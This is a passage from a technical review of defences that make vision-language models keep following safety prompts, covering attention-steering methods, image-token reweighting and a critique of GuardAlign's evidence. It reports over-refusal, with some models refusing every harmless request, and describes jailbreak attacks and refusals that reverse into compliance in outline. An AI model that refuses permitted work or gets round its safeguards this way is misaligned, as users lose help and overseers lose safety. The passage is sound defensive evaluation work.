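SEKA, from Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, changes the chosen text's keys before the model computes any attention. The new key for a token $j$ in that text is

$$k'_j = k_j + \frac{g^{+}P^{+}k_j + g^{-}P^{-}k_j}{2},$$

where $g^{+}$ and $g^{-}$ set the strength. The matrices $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ each keep only the part of the key that lies in certain directions. To find the directions, the researchers recorded the keys of the same words in prompts with a relevant question and in prompts with an irrelevant one. $P^{+}$ keeps the directions most prominent with the relevant question, and $P^{-}$ keeps those least prominent with the irrelevant one. SEKA edits only heads in which the two sets of keys differ by more than a threshold.

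The edit changes the attention score by the dot product of the query and the added part of the key, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The change therefore depends on the attending token's query and can be negative. If the added part were $\gamma k_j$, the rule would multiply the key's scores by $1+\gamma$, which is the selector reading of GuardAlign's formula without its check for positive scores. A key edit can't include that check because the same key is used with many queries, and its scores may be positive for some and negative for others.

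SEKA's boost doesn't grow with the context, but it lasts through decoding without extra computation because the model can store the edited keys and reuse them for every new token. The boost therefore acts directly on response tokens' attention, unlike the boost in GuardAlign's rule as printed.

CounterFact tests whether a model answers from a new fact in the prompt that contradicts an old one. Qwen3-14B preferred the new fact in 37.6% of cases unaided, 76.8% with PASTA and 98.9% with SEKA. Choosing the right heads and directions was essential. With random directions in all heads, Qwen3-4B's score for changing every pronoun fell from 90.5 to 37.0.

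Putting two asterisks on each side of the important text is much simpler than SEKA and sometimes worked as well. It raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy at naming a person's occupation from 85.2% to 90.9%, slightly above SEKA's 90.3%. On CounterFact, however, it raised the model's score only from 37.6% to 45.5%, far below SEKA's.

SEKA was not tested on safety. Its directions encode relevance to a question, but a safety prompt applies to every harmful request without addressing its specific topic. Directions derived from new contrasting prompts, harmful and harmless, might work better for safety.

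### A boost that grows with the response

To slow the loss of a prompt's influence, Xiang used a bias that grows with the length of the text, and also tried weaker versions as a practical remedy. At half strength, the factor $c$ is the square root of the text's length divided by the prompt's length. If attention is spread equally, this raises the prompt's share from 5% to 19.1%. After the text has doubled in length, it raises the share from 2.5% to 14.0%. The half-strength bias offsets the growing context better than a fixed boost but less well than SpotLight.

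In Pythia-160m, this half-strength bias raised perplexity by 2.6%, compared with 16.1% at full strength. With it, the prompt's effect on the hidden states in layer 11 shrank about 7-fold between token 16 and token 1,024, compared with 15-fold without the bias.

Xiang then told two instruction-following Qwen2.5 models to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens. With the boost at half strength, the share of outputs entirely in French rose from 31% to 94% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 84% and reached 94% to 100%, depending on the boost. A constant boost with the same average strength did equally well.

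The results were similar in conversations. The larger model wrote a story over eight turns while the user asked for each new chapter in English. Each setting was tested on 32 conversations. Without a boost, 25 stayed in French throughout. The growing bias raised this to 27 at a low strength and 29 at a higher one, while constant boosts of matching strength gave 27 and 28. These differences are too small to rank the rules. Xiang concludes that the benefit comes from extra attention to the instruction, not from how the boost changes with length.

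As a side effect, the models repeated the instruction more often. When Xiang forced the larger model to keep writing to a fixed length, the share of outputs whose second half discussed the instruction rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of that text was filler after the story had ended. In the conversations, where replies could end naturally, the extra repetition was mostly in the first reply, and the constant boost caused more of it than the growing one (12.9 against 8.6 words per 1,000 at the higher strength).

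For a safety prompt, the equivalent would be a response filled with repeated claims to be harmless and ethical. That would irritate users, and a tester who searches for safety wording could mistake it for a refusal.

### Tests on harmful requests

Venkateswaran and Contractor ran the broadest safety test of a rule that boosts attention to an instruction. They gave their seven text-only models a system prompt that listed harmful topics and told the model to respond "I cannot answer" to requests about them. The test used 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones written to look suspicious, all from WildJailbreak.

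SpotLight increased how often models refused in any wording by 6.2% on average, and how often they refused in the prescribed wording by 9.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 9.4% and 28.3%. The first measure is the better guide to safety because the second mostly measures whether models use the prescribed wording. Models also did better when the instructions came before the request than after it, with or without SpotLight.

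SpotLight raised the share of harmless requests that models answered by 2% on average, though the share fell slightly for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. With PASTA, some models refused harmful requests at least as often as with SpotLight, but Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request. Raising SpotLight's target from 10% had a similar but milder effect, as models refused more harmful requests and answered noticeably fewer harmless ones.

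The responses in these tests were fairly short, and the results count refusals without tracking whether they last to the end of the response. The results show that extra attention makes a model more likely to refuse, but they provide little evidence about whether it prevents the model from reversing its refusal after "However".

InstABoost's evidence on safety is weaker. In the toxicity task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had to complete 100 sentences that had led it to write toxic text, with an instruction to be respectful and positive. Success meant that an automatic toxicity score fell from above 0.5 to below it. The plain instruction succeeded in 64% of cases and InstABoost in 62%, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the boost made no visible difference. (The paper's jailbreaking scores measure how often a model complied with harmful requests, so a high score there is not a success for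 safety.)

A boost strengthens whatever text it covers, so the deployer's software has to mark the safety prompt's tokens itself and must not let the user's message determine where the boosted text begins or ends.

#### Turning down the image

Dynamic token reweighting is a defence made for vision-language models, and it leaves the instruction alone. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, give every image token a weight between 0 and 1 and search for the weights that best undo the image's effect on safety. Let $f(x)$ be the last input token's hidden state, $f(x(w))$ the same state with image weights $w$, and $d$ the direction from harmful to harmless text requests. The method minimises

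$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{f(x(w)) \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert} + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) - f(x(w)) \rVert_2 .$$

The first term moves the state away from "harmless", and the second keeps it close to its original position so that the model can still use the image. All weights start at 1, and about four steps of optimisation are enough. The method then removes the image tokens with the lowest weights.

The method relies on harmful requests being able to shift further than harmless ones. In a check with 100 requests of each kind, reweighting attention to the image moved the harmful requests much further towards the harmful side. Computing the direction $d$ takes only 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts.

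The table gives attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, here the percentage of harmful requests that drew a response GPT-4o judged harmful. The HADES column shows results for the strongest HADES attack, which combines a generated image, written words and an optimised perturbation. AdaShield is a defence that refines a safety prompt.

| Defence | HADES | MM-SafetyBench, picture and text | JailBreakV-28K, blank image |
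|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 78.2 | 47.3 |
| AdaShield | 10.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| ShiftDC | 32.4 | 14.5 | 29.1 |
| Dynamic token reweighting | 9.1 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

A good safety prompt stopped attacks almost as well as reweighting did, without changing attention. The two differed more in ordinary use. On MM-Vet, a LLaVA model built on Llama 2 scored 50.3 for recognising what is in an image, both without a defence and with reweighting, but 36.2 with the AdaShield prompt. Reweighting still lowered the mathematics score from 29.2 to 23.8.

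These results fit the view that some failures begin with the image, before the safety prompt's influence fades. Reducing attention to the image and increasing attention to the prompt could work together, but researchers would then need to measure the effect of each separately.

#### Sharpening attention within the request

*Attention Slipping* (2025) proposes a defence that sharpens attention within the user's request, so that the harmful part of it can't get lost among other words. The usual way to sharpen attention is to divide the scores by a temperature $\tau$ below 1 before softmax:

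$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}/\tau}}.$$

Sharpening gives more weight to whatever already has the highest score. In the three-token example from the first section, the safety prompt, image and question had scores of 1, 2 and 0, and the safety prompt's weight was 0.24. With $\tau = 0.5$, that weight falls to 0.12, while the image's rises from 0.67 to 0.87. Sharpening all the attention could therefore make a fading safety prompt fade further. Sharpening only the attention to the request avoids this, but the text of a request like FigStep's has no harmful words to emphasise.

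### What the rules cost

Every rule here requires access to the model's internals, so none works through an ordinary API. PASTA also requires a search for the attention heads to reweight. Zhang and colleagues tested each head separately on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, or about 4 million runs for LLaMA-7B's 1,024 heads. The search happens once per model, but the later tests with safety instructions suggest that its results don't always transfer.

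Rules that change attention weights conflict with fast attention code, which never stores the full table of weights. Li and colleagues timed PASTA and SEKA on Qwen3-8B with inputs of about 4,400 tokens. PASTA raised the time per input from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and memory for a batch of ten from 27.6 to 50.8 gigabytes. SEKA took 0.58 seconds and used almost no extra memory. A version of SEKA that chooses its directions for each prompt took 0.82 seconds and used 43.2 gigabytes.

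SpotLight needs the current share of attention before it can set the bias. In tests by Venkateswaran and Contractor, responses took 3% to 33% longer with it. It is also incompatible with some of the usual ways of saving memory. Dynamic token reweighting computes gradients for each request, but it raised the average time per query only from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds, partly because it discards image tokens.

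In principle, an engineer can add a fixed bias without the table of weights by appending one number to every query and key. This number is 1 in the queries, $B\sqrt{d_k}$ in the safety prompt's keys and 0 in all other keys. The ordinary dot product, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, then includes the bias $B$. Fast code that accepts vectors of this length could run InstABoost without being modified.

Boosting the prompt takes attention away from the image, the question and the rest of the text. If the prompt starts with 5% of the attention, tripling its weights reduces the attention on everything else by 9%. SpotLight with a target of 30% reduces it by 20%, and PASTA reduces it by 83% in each head it steers. None of the studies that boost an instruction measured how this affects a model's reading of an image.

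In text, the loss shows up as answers that don't address the question. Guardieiro and colleagues told a model to sound sad and asked it how it defined art. With a SpotLight target of 20%, the model gave a sad answer about art, but at 40% it described its sadness and never mentioned art. InstABoost still produced a relevant answer with the weights multiplied by 19, even though that raises a 5% share of attention to 50%. The difference is probably that only SpotLight forces heads that normally put little attention on the instruction to attend to it. Boosting a safety prompt too strongly could likewise make a model lecture about ethics when the user wanted the price on a menu.

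### Choosing a rule

Someone without access to the model's internals can still emphasise the safety prompt by marking or repeating it in the text. In a five-turn test by Venkateswaran and Contractor, accuracy at following instructions fell by about 20% over the conversation when the instructions appeared only at the start, and by about 5% when every turn repeated them. SpotLight did better still, but repetition adds only a few tokens and is a fair baseline for any method that changes attention.

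With full access to the model, a small fixed bias is the best starting point. It needs no search for heads and no training data, and its effect doesn't depend on the zero point of a head's attention scores. It also doesn't disturb heads that don't use the prompt. Doubling or tripling the weights is a sensible first range, applied to both the question's tokens and the response's tokens.

SpotLight is worth considering mainly for long conversations, with a target near 10% rather than 30%. Another option is a bias that grows with length. Xiang's trial found no clear advantage over a constant bias, though one might appear in conversations much longer than eight turns. If fast attention code is essential and the engineer can't extend the keys, SEKA is the natural choice, but it first needs a new search for directions that suit safety prompts. PASTA is hard to recommend for safety because two models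 refused everything when it was used.

If probes show that the model doesn't detect the harm in an image, a stronger instruction won't help much. Dynamic token reweighting is then the better choice, because it changes how the image affects the model's assessment of the request.

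## Judging whether calibration made the model safer

The seven models in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison gave fewer unsafe responses with GuardAlign than without it in every safety test reported. But GuardAlign combines image blanking (masking), a safety prompt and amplified attention to that prompt, so these results don't show whether the amplification had any effect. In this section, "safety signal" means how far the finished response refuses or otherwise avoids harm.

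### The published results

The seven models have 7 to 13 billion parameters. A judge model, MD-Judge, labelled their responses. Zhu and colleagues compared GuardAlign with two other defences that need no training, including ECSO, the self-check and captioning method of Gou and colleagues.

ETA, the stronger rival, also begins with an ordinary response. If both its CLIP image check and a reward model, which scores how good and safe a response is, raise an alarm, ETA starts a new response with "As an AI assistant," and writes it sentence by sentence. For each sentence the model proposes five candidates, and ETA keeps the one with the highest score

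$$S(O_i) = r(O_{\le i}) + \alpha_i\,u(O_i).$$

Here $r(O_{\le i})$ is the reward model's score for the response through sentence $i$, and $u(O_i)$ is that sentence's CLIP similarity to the image. The weight $\alpha_i$ is 0 for the first sentence and $1/i$ after that. Ding and colleagues added this step to prevent responses that start safely from turning harmful after "However". A harmful sentence should get a low score, so ETA can reject it during generation without changing attention.

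The table gives unsafe response rates in percent. The "optimised" test pairs noise images tuned to draw out harmful answers with an instruction to begin by agreeing.

| Model | Test | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPA-VL | 46.04 | 23.40 | 16.98 | 10.31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MM-SafetyBench | 40.46 | 15.89 | 15.83 | 9.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 58.60 | 37.40 | 7.80 | 3.40 |
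| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Optimised | 97.50 | 95.00 | 22.50 | 15.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | FigStep | 61.60 | 15.00 | 22.60 | 14.29 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | SPA-VL | 15.85 | 13.56 | 6.79 | 5.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | SPA-VL | 7.17 | 6.58 | 2.64 | 1.25 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | FigStep | 41.60 | 35.20 | 8.20 | 3.50 |

GuardAlign had the lowest unsafe-response rate for all seven models on all five tests, though sometimes by a small margin. It also helped a model that already had safety training. Fine-tuning alone lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate on SPA-VL to 12.96%, and adding GuardAlign lowered it to 9.37%.

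ECSO did almost nothing against the optimised attack. To find out why, Ding and colleagues put ECSO's self-check into ETA, which cut the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B from 95.0% to 25.0%, close to ETA's own 22.5%. The self-check had therefore flagged most of the harmful responses, but answering again from a caption didn't fix them, probably because the written request was harmful too.

For all seven models, the figures for ETA and for the undefended model match those in Ding and colleagues' paper to the second decimal. ETA samples its candidate sentences at random, so a rerun would almost certainly have given slightly different rates, and Zhu and colleagues probably copied the figures. If so, a difference in set-up, such as the limit on response length, could account for part of GuardAlign's lead.

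#### Larger models and attacks on the defence

Zhu and colleagues found that unsafe response rates saturate on InternVL2.5 with 38 and 78 billion parameters, so for these models they report scores from 0 to 10 given by GPT-4o. Across three settings of MM-SafetyBench, GuardAlign raised the scores by 0.35 to 0.45 points for the smaller model and by 0.82 to 0.98 for the larger. The scores don't measure how many unsafe responses GuardAlign prevented.

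The tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4V used only masking, since outsiders can't change attention in those models. Scores rose by 0.05 to 0.21 points, but this is not evidence about calibration.

Zhu and colleagues also tried attacks meant to get past the image check. On MM-SafetyBench, the undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to between 69.09% and 90.30% of the attacked requests, compared with 4.27% to 5.93% with ETA and 2.15% to 3.65% with GuardAlign.

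These results are hard to reconcile with the main table, where GuardAlign's rate on MM-SafetyBench is 9.65% without an adaptive attack. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the original image, so an effective adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as that image does. Either the requests or the judging differed between the two tests, or the attacks were poorly suited to the defence.

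#### Usefulness and speed

With GuardAlign, LLaVA-1.5-7B did slightly better on all six general tests. On VQAv2, for example, its accuracy rose from 78.51% to 79.21%. This is odd for a safety defence. Zhu and colleagues suggest that masking removes distracting parts of the image and that calibration steadies how the model combines image and text. This explanation is a guess, because they did not run the general tests with one component at a time.

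They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers to SPA-VL's harmless questions. GuardAlign's answer beat or tied ETA's in 79.8% of cases, but without the number of ties, we can't tell which method won more often. Against the undefended model, GuardAlign won or tied in 93.6% of cases, while Ding and colleagues report 96.6% for ETA.

GuardAlign adds much less running time than ETA. Running the harmful half of SPA-VL took 37 minutes without a defence, 42 with GuardAlign and 150 with ETA. On MM-SafetyBench, GuardAlign increased the running time by about 9%, while ETA multiplied it by 2.7. ETA is slowest on harmful requests, because they trigger its rewriting. On two sets of ordinary questions, Ding and colleagues found that ETA delayed each response from LLaVA-1.5-7B by 0.05 to 0.14 seconds.

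### How firm the lead over ETA is

SPA-VL has 265 harmful requests, so ETA's 16.98% is 45 unsafe responses. GuardAlign's 10.31% would be 27.3, and none of its seven rates on SPA-VL corresponds to a whole number of responses. These rates may be averages over several runs, but the paper doesn't give the number of runs.

If GuardAlign gave 27 unsafe responses and ETA gave 45, the 95% Wilson intervals for their unsafe response rates are about 7% to 14% for GuardAlign and 13% to 22% for ETA. The intervals overlap slightly, but the difference could still be real. Both methods answered the same requests, so the right comparison counts the requests where only one of them gave an unsafe response.

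Those counts aren't published, but the totals limit them. In the case least favourable to GuardAlign, the two methods fail on entirely different requests, so only GuardAlign is safe on 45 requests and only ETA is safe on 27. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven a little less than 5% of the time. If both methods fail on any of the same requests, chance is a worse explanation.

So the choice of requests probably doesn't explain the lead. The calculation leaves out other sources of error, including the copied baselines and the choice of settings. Zhu and colleagues tried five calibration strengths, apparently on these same requests, and GuardAlign's 10.31% is the lowest of the resulting rates. The choice of strength made little difference, but they also varied the masking threshold, which could matter more. Ding and colleagues likewise examined ETA's thresholds on SPA-VL.

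### What the amplification added

Zhu and colleagues removed parts of GuardAlign to see what each contributes, but they report only three combinations for LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL. The unsafe response rate was 46.04% with none of the parts, 32.12% with the safety prompt and amplification, and 10.31% with masking as well. They didn't report masking alone. They also didn't report the safety prompt without amplification, so the fall from 46.04% to 32.12% combines the effect of the prompt with the effect of amplifying the model's attention to it.

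The closest substitute for the missing prompt-only result is the 30.94% that Ding and colleagues measured with their added opening alone, slightly lower than the rate with GuardAlign's amplified prompt. The average helpfulness score from GPT-4-Turbo was also higher, at 8.25 out of 10 against 8.05.

The two set-ups differ in important ways. ETA adds its opening to the response rather than the input, and only when both checks raise an alarm, while GuardAlign adds its prompt to every request. The samples are also small. If we treat them as independent, ETA's rate is better by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 points in GuardAlign's favour to 9.1 in ETA's. Amplification might still help by several points, but this comparison provides no evidence that it does.

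Masking probably did more. If masking and the amplified prompt each removed a fixed fraction of unsafe responses, independently of each other, masking alone would leave

$$46.04 \times \frac{10.31}{32.12} = 14.8\%.$$

This is only a rough estimate. Ding and colleagues did test ETA's two parts separately, and for ETA the same assumption predicts a rate of 21.6%, but the measured rate was 16.98%.

The other clue comes from the results at different calibration strengths. The unsafe response rate was 10.63% at a strength of 1.05 and 10.31% at 1.20. That difference of 0.32 points is smaller than the 0.38 points that one response in 265 represents. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method with amplification switched off.

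On the more plausible reading of GuardAlign's formula, a strength of 1.00 would mean no amplification. In the earlier example with four keys, the prompt's share of attention rises from 16.7% to 17.4% at a strength of 1.05 and to 19.7% at 1.20. A strength of 1.20 adds four times as much to each score as 1.05 does, but prevents less than one more unsafe response. Unless nearly all the benefit comes from the increase from 1.00 to 1.05, the amplification did very little for safety.

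On the other readings, 1.05 is already a strong boost, and the results don't show what happens between no amplification and that level. The helpfulness score did rise, from 8.26 at a strength of 1.05 to 8.63 at 1.20, so the setting may affect responses in ways that labeling them safe or unsafe doesn't measure.

### Two counts of the same responses

MD-Judge labeled 10.31% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses on SPA-VL as unsafe when GuardAlign was used. Phrase matching gave an attack success rate of 32.71%, but it counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success, even harmless advice. At least 22.4% of the responses, or about 59, therefore had no listed phrase but were not labeled unsafe by MD-Judge.

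Phrase matching can also undercount unsafe responses. On FigStep with an added instruction to begin by agreeing, LLaVA-1.5-13B with GuardAlign had an attack success rate of 3.00% by phrase matching but an unsafe response rate of 16.30%. At least 13.3% of its responses therefore contained a listed refusal phrase but were still unsafe. In these cases, the model may have begun to refuse and then complied, which is the failure GuardAlign is meant to prevent.

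A simpler possibility is that some responses contain a refusal phrase without ever refusing. The list of refusal phrases includes "as an ai", and GuardAlign's safety prompt tells the model that it can begin with "As an AI assistant". A response could begin that way and then comply. The list also includes "legally" and "illegal", which a harmful answer might use. To find out, someone would have to read the responses or label their sentences by position, as described earlier.

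MD-Judge is a language model that takes only text as input, so it can't check whether an answer fits the image. If masking removes the object that a question is about, the vision-language model may describe something else, and MD-Judge would correctly label the response safe even though it is useless.

### What harmful requests alone can't show

#### Refusing harmless requests

Zhu and colleagues say that GuardAlign avoids excessive refusals, but they report no test of over-refusal. Over-refusal shows up on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, whereas VQAv2 and the other general tests consist of ordinary questions, which even an overcautious model will usually answer.

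Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test, *VSCBench*, from such pairs. Half of its 3,600 items combine one question with similar images that call for different answers, such as an edible mushroom and a poisonous one. The other half are harmful and harmless written requests containing words like "kill", converted into combinations of image and text. A model scores well only if it refuses or warns on the unsafe items and does neither on the safe ones.

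On the image pairs, LLaVA-1.6-7B handled 91.6% of the safe items correctly but only 30.5% of the unsafe ones. A model trained for safety on SPA-VL's training data handled 77.5% of the unsafe items correctly but only 44.7% of the safe ones. A test with only harmful requests would have shown a clear improvement and missed the drop on safe items.

Geng and colleagues also tried to correct models without retraining them. Showing Gemini 1.5 Pro one example raised its score on unsafe pornographic images from 6.3% to 71.2%, but lowered its score on the safe ones by 2.7 points. An instruction to assess the input's safety first, which resembles a safety prompt, gave mixed results and lowered accuracy on two general tests, though less than giving examples did. VSCBench can overstate safety because it counts a response as safe if it warns the user and then gives the harmful content.

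Some requests call for something between an answer and a refusal. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe images of written instructions, some harmful and some harmless. In their view, the best response to a harmful image describes it and warns about the text without spreading it. GPT-5-Nano did this most often, for 12.9% of the harmful images. GPT-4.1 refused to describe 70.4% of the harmful images and 0.6% of the harmless ones. GPT-5 refused only 2.8% of the harmful images and described nearly all the rest without a warning.

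It is debatable whether a refusal is wrong here, since describing the image can mean copying out the harmful text. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that their counts of refusals and safe descriptions partly overlap. The test would be useful for GuardAlign, because masking might blank the text the user wants described, and amplification might make the model refuse a harmless task.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, varied the request and the image separately, which shows whether refusals come from one or the other. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 2.0% of harmless requests without an image, 25.4% when the same requests came with an unrelated harmful image, and 42.9% when the image contained harmful text. On openly harmful requests, its refusal rate stayed between 97.0% and 99.8%, so a test with only those requests would have missed almost all of the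 image's effect.

#### The effect of having an image at all

Even a blank image can change whether a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank image to harmless requests that sound harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 12% to 46%, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely changed. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate also rose by about 30 percentage points when the researchers ran the model themselves, so the effect doesn't depend on filters around a commercial service.

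In some models the canvas had the opposite effect. Pixtral-12B answered 48% of harmful requests without an image and 81% with the canvas. Color also made a difference in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which refused 22 percentage points more often with a black canvas than with a white one.

GuardAlign sets the patches it removes to zero, which changes the image's overall colour and leaves less of it visible. Some of the fall in unsafe responses could come from these changes rather than from the removal of harmful content, which is a problem for any test of masking. A tester can check by blanking the same number of patches at random.

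The safety prompt needs a similar check. With no image attached, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 14% of the harmless requests. Adding a system message with only an instruction to respond to the text of the request raised this to 24%. If a neutral instruction can add 10 percentage points, a safety prompt's effect isn't necessarily due to its content about harm.

#### Labels that a shortcut can predict

Adding harmless requests to a test creates a new risk, because they may differ from the harmful ones in ways that are unrelated to safety but still let a model tell them apart. Barrios and Barrios (2026), in *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, audited six benchmarks for such shortcuts. In the chat part of MSSBench, unsafe images tend to be larger than safe ones. A rule based only on image size labelled 82.3% of the cases correctly, matching or beating six of the seven commercial models compared. In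 HoliSafe, the median model scored 0.831 at ranking requests by danger without the image, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The audit found no such shortcut in VSCBench, but it didn't cover SPA-VL or MM-SafetyBench. Ding and colleagues' check that CLIP separates safe from unsafe images has this weakness. Their safe images were ordinary photographs from COCO, and their unsafe ones came from MM-SafetyBench, which contains many generated images with printed words, so CLIP may have separated them partly by style. GuardAlign's image check also relies on CLIP, so its over-refusal test should use safe and unsafe images from the same source.

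### A fair test of the calibration

Testing the amplification requires four versions of the text, each with and without masking. The table shows which of these combinations have a published unsafe response rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B on SPA-VL.

| Text added to the request | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.04% | Not reported |
| Safety prompt | Not reported | Not reported |
| Safety prompt, amplified | 32.12% | 10.31% |
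| Neutral text, amplified | Not reported | Not reported |

The difference between the second and third rows is the effect of amplification. Measuring it in both columns matters because masking may already prevent most of the failures that amplification could prevent. In that case, amplification might help only when masking is not used.

The last row is the neutral-text control from the layer sweep. The neutral text matches the safety prompt in length, position and rise in attention share. If it makes the model safer too, the benefit may come simply from drawing attention away from a harmful image. Neutral text without amplification would also be worth testing, given how much one neutral sentence changed Gemini's behaviour.

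The tester should run all the conditions together, with the same requests, judge and limit on response length. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran their conditions together because the commercial models in their study gave varying answers even at settings meant to make the answers repeatable. The tester should use a separate set of requests to choose the settings for masking and amplification.

#### Early and late parts of the response

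A lower unsafe response rate could mean that the model refuses more often at the outset or that its refusals last longer. Suppose the safety prompt alone leaves 80 unsafe responses, of which 50 comply from the first sentence and 30 begin with a refusal but then comply. Amplification then lowers the total to 60. If 30 of these comply from the first sentence and 30 begin with a refusal, the model has become more likely to refuse at the outset, but as many refusals as before turn into compliance. If 50 comply from the first sentence and 10 begin with a refusal, 20 fewer refusals turn into compliance, as the fading explanation predicts.

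The judge should therefore see the whole response but label its early and late parts separately. The count of late reversals should include only requests that the model initially refuses in both conditions, as in the earlier test of whether refusals last.

The results should also include the safety prompt's share of attention, measured for response tokens at several positions and layers. If amplification doesn't raise that share, a null result provides little evidence about fading. If it does, and the model still abandons refusals just as often, the safety signal depends on something other than attention to the prompt. A rise in attention together with fewer late reversals would support Zhu and colleagues' account, unless the neutral text has the same effect.

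An evaluation should also measure over-refusal under all eight conditions, ideally with VSCBench's image pairs. Both images in a pair come with the same question, so a model that refuses more often for both has become more cautious without becoming better at telling them apart.

SPA-VL, with 265 requests, is too small for this test. Suppose amplification changes 10% of responses from unsafe to safe and 5% from safe to unsafe. With 265 requests, a paired test at the usual 5% level would detect this net gain only about 56% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 470 requests. MM-SafetyBench has 1,680, which would also provide enough responses that open with a refusal to compare how long the refusals last.
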